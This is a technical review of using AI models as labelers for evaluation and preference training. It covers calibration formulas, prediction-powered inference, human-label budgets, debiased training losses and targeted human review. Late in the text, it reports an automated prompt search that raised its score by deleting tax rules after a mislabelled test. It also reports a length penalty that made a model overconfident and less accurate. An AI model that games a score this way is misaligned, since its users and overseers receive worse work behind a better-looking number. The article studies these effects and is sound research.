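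People had already labeled GPT-4's feedback, and labeling five more models' feedback took about 200 person-hours. Calibrating on five of these six models gave a maximum error of 1.2 points on the remaining one. The best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least 4 of the 14 labelers did, had a maximum error of 2.8 points.

The comparison probably makes the regression look better than it is. Calibrating on five models leaves only one to test, so the regression's 1.2 is an average of six single errors, whereas the 2.8 appears to be the largest of six. The true scores were also close together, between 86.5% and 95.4%, so guessing that each model would match the average of the other five gives an average error of only 2.3 points. The regression does better than that, but the improvement is modest for so much annotation.

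It also assumes that a labeler's error rates are the same for every model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Self-preference violates this assumption, but only one of the 14 labelers judges its own feedback at a time. A bias towards one model's style would cause larger errors if most of the labelers shared it.

### A false finding despite good agreement

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. One demonstration tests whether the quality of student writing differs across four topics. It uses 860 essays by US students learning English, all scored by trained raters.

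Six AI models from different providers scored every essay from 1 to 5, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the human raters was a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". These are the results of testing for any difference between topics:

| Scores used | p-value |
|---|---|
| Raw AI scores for all 860 essays | 0.00019 |
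| AI scores corrected with 30 human scores per topic | 0.31 |
| Human scores for all 860 essays | 0.47 |

The raw AI scores suggest a clear difference between essays on being busy and essays on distance learning, but the human scores show none. The panel rated the essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and those on distance learning 0.06 points too low. These biases are small compared with the spread of individual scores, so they barely affect kappa, but averaging hundreds of essays makes them look like a real effect. A labeler that slightly favours its own model would distort a comparison of models in the same way.

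The outcome didn't depend on which essays happened to be chosen for human scoring. Arawjo drew the human-scored sample 300 times, and the corrected test showed a difference in 5% of the draws, the rate expected when no difference exists. The human scores alone gave a similarly low rate of false findings, but adding the AI scores made the results more precise. With them, 30 human scores per topic gave about the same precision as 47 human scores alone.

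A correction can also reveal a real difference that the labeler's bias hides. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, a labeler that favours long answers scored answers from a plain-writing prompt 0.08 points lower than those from the original prompt on a 25-point scale. With 15 human-scored answers per prompt, the corrected estimate put the plain-writing prompt 1.43 points ahead, close to the true difference of 1.5. The labeler's agreement with the human scores had again looked reassuring despite its bias, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

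In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings from raw AI scores were most common when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This is likely because even a small constant bias becomes statistically significant when a labeler makes little random error. The correction is therefore still needed when agreement is high, although fewer human labels are needed for the same precision.

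## How many human labels an evaluation needs

Each model in a comparison needs its own calibration sample, so the number of human labels grows with every model added. The size of each sample depends on how precise the score has to be, how well the AI labels predict the human ones, and how many answers the AI labeler judges. A few short formulas give the size in most cases.

In an evaluation without AI labels, if people would pass a share θ of a model's answers, a 95% interval from n human labels extends about 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) to either side of the score. For a score near 50%, an interval 10 points wide (0.05 on each side) takes 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 384, labels. An interval half as wide takes four times as many.

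### The two-stage formula

Kim treats an evaluation as a sample in two stages. The AI labeler judges all N answers, and people then judge a random n of them. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without an AI labeler. R² is the squared correlation between the human labels and the best prediction of them from the AI labels. It is 0 if the AI labels predict nothing and 1 if they predict every human label. Kim's variance equation can be rearranged to

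1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

The human labels alone have to average out the variation that the AI labels miss, while all N answers help to average out the rest. Solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, the target n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the AI labeler judges 2,000 answers. The developer then needs 60/0.93, or 65 human labels. With an R² of 0.2, the same target needs 160/0.98, or about 163. More AI labels can never push n below a floor of n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in the first case and 160 in the second. For a target of 200, the formula gives these numbers of human labels:

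| R² | 400 AI labels | 2,000 AI labels | 10,000 AI labels | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 163 | 161 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

Going from 2,000 to 10,000 AI labels saves at most four human labels in any row, but a better labeler saves far more. The formula gives the number of items, so if three people judge each item, the evaluation needs three times as many judgments.

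For pass-or-fail labels, R² follows from the labeler's error rates, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With J for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and p for the share of answers the AI passes, their formulas reduce to

R² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

A labeler with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6. For a model with a true score of 50%, p is 0.6 and R² is 0.36 × 0.25/0.24, or 0.375. For a model with a true score of 10%, the same labeler has an R² of only 0.14, so an R² measured on one model may not hold for another.

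### When a correction costs more labels than it saves

Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches the floor in the two-stage formula if AI labels are unlimited. Other corrections can do much worse. The comparison below uses the labeler just described, a true score of 50%, an interval 10 points wide and unlimited AI labels. The number of human labels is v × (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,537 × v, where v is the variance that a method has to average out. The values of v come from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in the comparison of corrections by Chen and colleagues:

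- **People alone:** v is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which takes 384 labels.
- **Inverting the error rates, with equal numbers of good and bad answers:** v is 2 × (0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1)/0.6² = 0.417, which takes 640.
- **Basic prediction-powered inference:** the labeler disagrees with people on 20% of answers and scores 10 points too high on average, so v is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, which takes 292.
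- **Tuned prediction-powered inference:** v is 0.25 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.156, which takes 240.

Inverting the error rates takes 256 more labels than ignoring the AI labeler altogether. The penalty is larger when the true score is far from 50%:

| True score | People alone | Inverted error rates | Basic prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 1,460 | 326 | 119 |
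| 50% | 384 | 640 | 292 | 240 |
| 90% | 138 | 640 | 179 | 105 |

Lee and colleagues calculate when inversion is better than using human labels alone. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85.4%, assuming they are equal and the calibration answers are a random sample. At 85.4%, inversion is better only for true scores near 50%. At 90%, it is better for true scores between about 17% and 83%. The main reason to choose inversion is still that it can reuse old calibration labels.

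One example in Lee and colleagues' paper could make the number of labels needed seem much smaller, but it is a poor guide for a model with an ordinary score. For this same labeler and a raw score of 30%, they say that about 200 calibration labels give an interval shorter than 10 points. The corrected score in that example is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, which is zero. Scores can't be negative, so the part of the interval below zero doesn't count towards its length. Without that cut-off, their variance formula gives about 1,800 labels.

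Self-preference also increases the number of human labels an evaluation needs. If the labeler's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on its own model's answers, R² falls from 0.375 to 0.27, and the tuned method needs about 279 human labels instead of 240. A developer who collects the same number of human labels for every candidate will get the least precise score for the labeler's own model, which most needs checking.

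### Why a weaker labeler can at best halve the number

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that an AI labeler no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human labels a developer needs. The result applies when the labeler agrees with people on at least half of the answers but its rate of agreement is no higher than the model's true score, because R² is then at most 0.5.

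The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method can have a lower variance than tuned prediction-powered inference, so AI labels can save at most a share R² of the human ones. It uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. The second part shows that R² can't exceed 0.5. Dorner and colleagues do this with calculus, by checking every point where R² could reach its maximum. A shorter argument gives the same result:

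1. The rate of agreement counts the good answers the labeler passes and the bad answers it fails. The true score counts the good answers it passes and the good answers it fails. If agreement is no higher than the true score, the labeler fails at least as many good answers as bad ones. At most half of the answers it fails are therefore bad.
2. At most half of the answers it passes are bad too. Otherwise it would be wrong more often than right overall, and agreement would be below 50%.
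3. Let β be the share of all answers that are bad, and let m be the share of bad answers in a given answer's group, passed or failed. R² equals (average of m² − β²)/(β(1 − β)). If M is the larger of the two values of m, the average of m² is at most Mβ. R² is therefore at most (M − β)/(1 − β), which is never more than M, and M is at most 0.5.

Most labelers have an R² well below the limit of 0.5. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, and a labeler passes 810 of the good ones and fails 40 of the 100 bad ones. It agrees with people 85% of the time, but its R² is only 0.07 because 90 of the 130 answers it fails are good. For R² to get close to 0.5, bad answers have to be rare, and the labeler has to catch all of them while wrongly failing only about as many good ones. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that every agreement rate from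 50% to just below 100% is compatible with an R² of zero.

The saving is smallest when a labeler shares the new model's mistakes. Suppose the labeler grades the new model's answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and the new model gets every question right that the labeler does, and some others. The labeler then marks every wrong answer as correct, because it made the same mistake. R² is then at most 1/9, so even unlimited AI labels save at most 11% of the human labels.

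Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in tests with models from 2024. On the MMLU exam, the largest possible saving in labels stayed below half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark, some savings came close to half but none exceeded it. Savings rose a little when the labeler gave a probability instead of a verdict, and Llama 3.1 405B could then save slightly more than half when it judged Llama 3 70B.

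The limit doesn't apply when the labeler is more accurate than the candidate. For example, if the labeler makes at most half as many mistakes, the developer may need only a quarter of the human labels. A labeler can be more accurate when it is a strong model judging a small one, when it was trained for the task, or when judging is easier than answering. A labeler that sees a worked solution may recognise a correct proof that it couldn't have written. The proof of the limit also assumes that people label a simple random sample, so a sample that targets the labeler's likely mistakes can do better.

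### Spending more labels where the labeler is weak

If the labeler is reliable on some kinds of answer and poor on others, people should label a larger share of the answers it labels poorly. Kim's example has two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 human-only labels, the best plan uses 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. A plan with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second also reaches the target, but it uses 195 labels.

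The comparison with 195 exaggerates the gain, because that plan puts most of the labels where they are least useful. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the best plan saves only 7. In Kim's other calculations, the saving over equal rates reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but was barely over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. If the human labels vary equally in both groups, the best sampling rate for each group is proportional to √(1 − R²). A developer who doesn't know R² for each group loses little by using equal rates.

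Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea to inversion. They first collect about 10 human labels each for good and bad answers, then give more labels to the class that adds more uncertainty. For the labeler in the earlier comparison, the best split lowers the total only from 640 to about 614 labels. That split is also hard to arrange, because an answer's class is unknown until a person has judged it.

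*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer its own chance of human review, proportional to the square root of the AI labeler's expected squared error on that answer, up to 100%. If the AI labeler is wrong on 1% of easy answers and 36% of hard ones, people review hard answers at six times the rate of easy ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer subtracts the AI label from the human label for each reviewed answer and divides the result by that answer's chance of review.

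On Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, this method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive labels alone would have needed. However, the expensive labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of people. The cheap labeler was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the two probably agreed more than an AI labeler and a person would. The method still improved results on a question-answering dataset with human labels, but targeting added little to random sampling because the labeler's estimated uncertainty hardly varied.

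The main danger of targeting human review is that the labeler may be confident but wrong. If an answer has a 2% chance of review and a person finds that the labeler got it wrong, that one error counts 50 times and can change the score sharply. A labeler that favours its own model's answers may be most confident about the ones it misjudges. Setting a minimum review rate for every answer, such as 10%, limits the effect of any one error and requires only a modest amount of extra review.

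*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several AI labelers with different prices. The method chooses which labelers judge each answer, then samples human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, all within one budget.

### Pilot studies and their errors

All these calculations use an R², which developers usually estimate from a pilot with a small number of human labels. The estimate can be far off. If 50 labels give an R² of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.82. In Kim's example with 2,000 AI labels, the developer would need 99 human labels if R² is 0.53 and 39 if it is 0.82. If the developer collects 65 and R² is really 0.53, the result is only as precise as one from 133 human labels alone, instead of the intended 200.

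Kim therefore recommends planning with a deliberately low R², or repeating the calculation for a range of plausible values. The pilot should also be a random sample of the answers being evaluated. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (2025) gives a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure a labeler's agreement with people, which is another way to size a pilot.

The pilot labels can also contribute to the final estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the first 200 labels to estimate the sampling rates, then combine the human average from those 200 with the later estimate, giving more weight to the more precise one. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) leaves the pilot out of the final analysis, which is simpler but requires more labels. In either case, the developer should fix the final number of labels after the pilot. Stopping as soon as the result looks clear requires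 a sequential method, because ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of labels is fixed in advance.

### Problems with very small samples

For large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone, because it gives useless AI labels no weight. With few human labels it can do worse, because it estimates the weight λ from those same labels, and errors in λ add variance. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2025) calculates how good the AI labels have to be to make up for this. For normally distributed ratings, their correlation with the human labels has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.14 for 50.

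These thresholds can be harder to meet on other kinds of data. On a dataset of protein structures, the AI predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, yet tuning only began to reduce the error at around 10 labels.

The intervals are a bigger problem because the usual formula treats λ as if it were known. It therefore always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. With 20 labels from the protein dataset, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only ones. Reusing the labels also introduces a small bias. For the labeler with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.6 points at 20 labels.

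Cross-fitting solves most of this. The developer splits the human labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other and averages the results. This removes the bias, and on the protein data it gave more reliable intervals. Because each λ comes from half as many labels, the required correlation rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. In one of Mani and colleagues' illustrations, the tuned method was best for all plausible labelers with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. Fifty labels per candidate is therefore a sensible minimum for tuning, though most evaluations need more to get precise estimates.

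### Comparing two models

On a leaderboard, the difference between two models' scores matters more than either score. Suppose the true scores are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is again 10.5 × s²/d², where d is the gap, 0.05.

If the models answer different prompts, s² is the sum of their variances, about 0.5, so each model needs 2,100 human labels. If they answer the same prompts, the effect of hard and easy prompts partly cancels out. For example, if one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of prompts, s² is just under 0.30 and 1,250 prompts are enough.

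AI labels reduce both numbers, but the saving on shared prompts depends on a different R². Chen, Guo and Li show that it is the squared correlation between the human difference and the AI difference, which can be higher or lower than the R² for a single score. For the labeler used throughout, it is 0.26 instead of 0.375, assuming its mistakes on the two answers are independent. These are the total human labels for both models with unlimited AI labels:

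| Design | People alone | With AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 4,200 | 2,625 |
| Same prompts | 2,500 | 1,840 |

Using the same prompts saves more here than adding the AI labeler, and it costs nothing. Dorner and colleagues add that the best λ for estimating the difference between two models' scores isn't the best λ for estimating each score. Choosing a new λ for every pair makes each comparison more precise, but it gives each model several scores, and the results may not form a consistent ranking. With more than two models, one λ per model is usually better.

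### Dividing a budget between human and AI labels

Let c be the price of labelling one item by people and a the price of one AI label. The price a should include generating the answer if the developer wouldn't otherwise need it. When the AI scores are calibrated, the optimal sampling rate in Angelopoulos and colleagues' paper gives

N/n = √(R²/(1 − R²) × c/a)

The best number of AI labels per human label grows with the square root of the human-to-AI price ratio. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an AI label and R² is 0.5, the best ratio is 10 AI labels per human label. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* derives a similar square-root rule.

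Suppose a developer has $6,000 to score one model's medical answers. Three physicians judge each answer at $10 apiece, so c is $30. The developer could use one of two models as a labeler, Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.3 cents per answer or GPT oss 20B at 0.008 cents, based on Plesner and colleagues' prices for grading medical tasks. Suppose also that a pilot finds an R² of 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for GPT oss 20B, and that the answers already exist.

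For the expensive labeler, the best ratio is √(1 × 30/0.1332), or about 15 AI labels per human label. One human label and its 15 AI labels cost $32, so the budget covers about 187 human labels and 2,900 AI labels. The ratio for the cheap labeler would be about 400 to 1, or 80,000 answers. Few developers have that many, so this plan stops at 10,000:

| Plan | Human-labelled items | AI labels | Spent on AI | Equivalent human-only items | Margin of error at 50% |
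|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 200 | 0 | $0 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| Cheap labeler | 200 | 10,000 | $0.80 | 283 | ±5.8 points |
| Expensive labeler | 187 | 2,900 | $386 | 351 | ±5.2 points |

The expensive labeler is worth its price here because it replaces physicians' time. With crowd workers, the cheap labeler is the better choice. At $2.20 per item, crowd workers alone could label 454 items on a $1,000 budget. Adding the expensive labeler would make the result as precise as 586 items labeled only by crowd workers, while adding the cheap one would make it as precise as 636.

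The developer can use the first 50 physician labels, which cost $1,500, as the pilot and run both labelers on the same answers. Fifty labels can't reliably distinguish an R² of 0.5 from one of 0.3, but choosing the wrong labeler would do little harm. If both labelers had an R² of 0.3, the plan with the expensive one would still be equivalent to 260 human-only items, compared with 283 for the cheap one and 200 for people alone.

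## Training on a mix of human and AI labels

Combining a few thousand human preference labels with many more AI labels in one training set barely reduces the AI labeler's bias, as with evaluation scores. Training then amplifies the bias that remains.

Take the earlier example, in which people choose the longer of two equally good answers half the time and an AI labeler chooses it 70% of the time. If a share h of the labels is human, the mixed data favour the longer answer 0.5h + 0.7(1 − h) of the time. Training then raises those odds to the power 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

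| Human share of labels | Preference for the longer answer in the data | Long answers after training, τ = 0.5 | Long answers after training, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 69% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 66% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 52% | 54% | 69% |

Even when humans provide 90% of the labels, a model trained at a common setting (τ = 0.1) writes long answers 69% of the time.

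Experiments also show that adding trusted labels to a simple mix improves results slowly. When Xia and colleagues trained a model to write summaries on a mix with 5% trusted labels, its summaries beat the reference summaries 67.1% of the time. Raising the trusted share to 30% increased this to 72.5%, still well below the 81.6% from training on trusted labels alone.

### Correcting the loss

Xia and colleagues' method, debiased direct preference optimization, uses the human labels to measure how far the labeler's bias distorts the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and then subtracts that distortion:

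corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The AI labeler therefore has to judge the human-labeled pairs too. The method applies the idea of prediction-powered inference to a loss instead of a score.

Let m be τ times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer 1 relative to answer 2. The loss is −ln σ(m) if the label favours answer 1 and −ln σ(−m) if it favours answer 2, where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). When the person and the AI agree about a pair, the two losses in the correction cancel. When the AI chose answer 1 and the person chose answer 2, the loss on the AI's label minus the loss on the person's label is −m. Subtracting this difference adds m to the loss, which pushes the model towards answer 2.

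Let answer 1 be the longer of two equally good answers. On the AI-labelled pairs, the loss has a slope of σ(m) − 0.7, so training on these pairs alone would stop when the model favours the longer answer 70% of the time. On the human-labelled pairs, the AI chooses the longer answer 20 points more often than people do, which adds 0.2 to the slope. The total, σ(m) − 0.5, is zero when m is zero, so the model ends up with no preference for length. This result does not depend on the number of AI labels.

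The weights are needed because human-labelled pairs often come from an older public dataset, whose answers differ from those the developer is training on. Each pair's weight is

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model behind the AI-labelled pairs would write the two answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities for the source of the human-labelled pairs. If the model is twice as likely as that source to write each answer, the pair gets a weight of 4. If both sets come from the same model, every weight is 1. When these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the weights. With sets of equal size, a pair that the classifier gives an 80% chance of belonging to the AI-labelled set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

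The correction has two weaknesses. The first is that it is noisy when there are few human labels. With 100 human-labelled pairs, the estimate of the 20-point length bias has a standard error of about 7 points, assuming the two verdicts on equally good answers are independent. If the estimate is 13 points, the model still learns a 57% preference for long answers, which training at τ = 0.1 turns into 94%.

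The other weakness is that the extra term for a disputed pair is linear, so it never levels off. A flexible model could keep lowering its loss by memorising those few pairs. Xia and colleagues' proof excludes this by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, a developer can hold out some human-labelled pairs and stop training when performance on them stops improving.

The proof also shows that one part of the remaining error shrinks as the number of AI labels grows, while another depends on the labeler's disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels. A labeler that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs therefore needs about a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%. Errors in the weights also matter less when the labeler is accurate.

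Xia and colleagues tested the method with three artificial biases. One labeler favoured the first film review it read, another favoured longer summaries, and the third favoured dialogue answers that were more probable under its own model, a form of self-preference. The labelers agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. No people took part in the labelling: a sentiment model supplied the trusted labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks. With 20% trusted labels, the trained models had these win rates:

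| Task and judge | Simple mix | Corrected loss | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. The dialogue results are uncertain because each win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points and comes from a single training run. On summaries, the corrected loss with 10% trusted labels (about 1,500 pairs) did roughly as well as the simple mix with 30%. Weighting the pairs added about half a point, which is within the margin of error.

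A second method in the same paper estimates the preference probabilities directly. Adding a term based only on the trusted labels raised the method's win rate on summaries from 69.8% to 75.8%. But that term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may explain part of the gain.

### Accepting some bias

When human labels are scarce, a slightly biased correction can be more accurate than a noisy unbiased one. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, make this trade at every training step. Their method computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, in three ways and combines them:

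gradient = a × (human labels, small batch) + b × (AI labels, large batch) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, the same small batch)

Setting a to 1 gives the full correction, with no bias. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 means training on AI labels alone. In between, the combined gradient keeps a share 1 − a of the AI labels' bias, whatever the value of b. If AI labels are unlimited, the expected error is smallest when

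a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B² is the squared bias of the AI-label gradient, and n is the number of human labels in the small batch, not in the whole dataset. S is the variation in the human-label gradient that the AI labels on the same items can't predict. With B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the expected squared errors are:

| Human labels per step | Best a | AI labels alone | Full correction | Best combination |
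|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

With 100 human labels per step, bias and noise are equally harmful, so the best weight is one half, which gives half the error of using only human or only AI labels. With 1,000, the human labels should get almost all the weight. Developers don't know B or S in advance, so the method adjusts a and b during training.

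The rule minimises the error of a single step. Over many steps, noise partly averages out, but the bias points in much the same direction each time. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias persists and describe a variant that gradually removes it. The rule also depends only on the total size of the bias, and the table of long answers shows that a preference of 52% can become 69% after training. A developer who knows of such a bias has a reason to keep *a* close to 1.

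In their largest preference test, Frankel and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a dataset of about 60,000 pairs. They measured how often the trained model favoured the right answer on new pairs:

| Human share of labels | Human labels only | Simple mix | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align with 5% human labels did better than 30% human labels alone. But the AI labels in this test were the original labels with 10% flipped at random, so the test provides little evidence about systematic bias. The pattern was similar in reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 72.1% with 5% trusted labels to 75.2% with 30%, and the full correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. All the language models trained had 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a larger model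 would gain.

They also trained reward models with real AI labelers of varying quality, again with 5% human labels:

| Labeler's agreement with people | Human labels only | Simple mix | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is suspicious because adding that labeler's labels appeared to improve accuracy by 5 points, even though it had a randomly initialised output layer and agreed with people only as often as expected by chance. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must therefore come from something other than information in the AI labels, such as smaller or steadier training steps. The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. ABC-Align reached 77% with 1% human labels and a 20% flip rate, but only about 68% in another test with more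 human labels (5%) and a lower flip rate (10%). The method is promising, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Choosing which items people label

Another way to get more from human labels is to spend them on the pairs that the AI labeler probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find these pairs with a reward model:

1. An AI labeler marks the better answer in every pair.
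2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both answers in each pair.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer the AI chose. A large gap suggests an easy pair. A gap near or below zero suggests a mistake.
4. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs just above them.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. It leaves out the doubtful ones in between.
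6. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The researchers used dialogues from the HH-RLHF dataset and summaries of Reddit posts, and took human labels from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. GPT-4o was the first labeler. Using human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs raised agreement with the human labels on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, using human labels for 7% of the pairs raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs for dialogues and 5.3 times as large for summaries.

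They then trained language models on the relabelled data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers with those of the starting model and produced these win rates:

| Training labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that targeted human labelling beat full human labelling because their method filters out noisy human labels. The result may also be partly due to an AI judge sharing some preferences with the model that produced the AI labels left in the data.

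Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough by itself. In a separate test, the researchers switched off parts of the method and measured accuracy after five rounds:

| Set-up | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and filtering, even well-chosen human labels disappeared among the AI labels, as they do in a simple mix.

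The method is weak at catching mistakes that the AI labeler makes consistently. If the labeler nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference, scores longer answers highly and ranks those pairs among the easy ones. People check fewer than 0.1% of the data there, which is enough to notice a labeler that has misunderstood the task but not one with a moderate bias. Reserving part of the human labeling budget for randomly chosen pairs would help people catch such biases.

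### Letting human labels guide AI curation

People can also influence far more labels than they write. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source and used human-verified pairs to decide which of the rest to trust.

In eight initial rounds, the researchers produced about a million pairs, some verified by people and the others labelled by AI. In each round, they tested their current reward model on the human-verified pairs and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or answered with low confidence. They added eight new pairs for each mistake and one for each correct answer given with 90% confidence. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

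The researchers processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. They kept a pair's original label if it agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-verified data and either their best reward model or the AI labelers. This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

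Curation mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs beat the earlier record. When the researchers tested the parts of a single round, filtering by AI models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Putting human-verified examples in the AI labelers' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI filtering without them.

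How people worked made a large difference too:

| Human labelling | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| With notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| With notes, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The first gain, 0.4 points, is smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between their test subsets beforehand, so quick unaided labels may have added nothing. In the best protocol, AI models wrote the notes and helped with the checking. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed how strongly AI suggestions can sway human labels, so a mistake shared by the assisting models and the AI labelers could pass as human-verified.

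### When fixing one bias creates another

A labeling error can change a model's behaviour when an optimizer acts on it, whereas in an evaluation the same error would only make one result wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search for a better prompt. One test case had its label reversed, so the agent was marked wrong for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. The search then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse.

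Removing a known bias can also push the model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every token. They ran each penalty strength with four random seeds. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

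Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning. Scores on a multiple-choice exam didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and exam results would have concluded that the penalty worked. The length penalty in Liu, Harrington and colleagues' medical experiment improved the score, so such penalties aren't always harmful.

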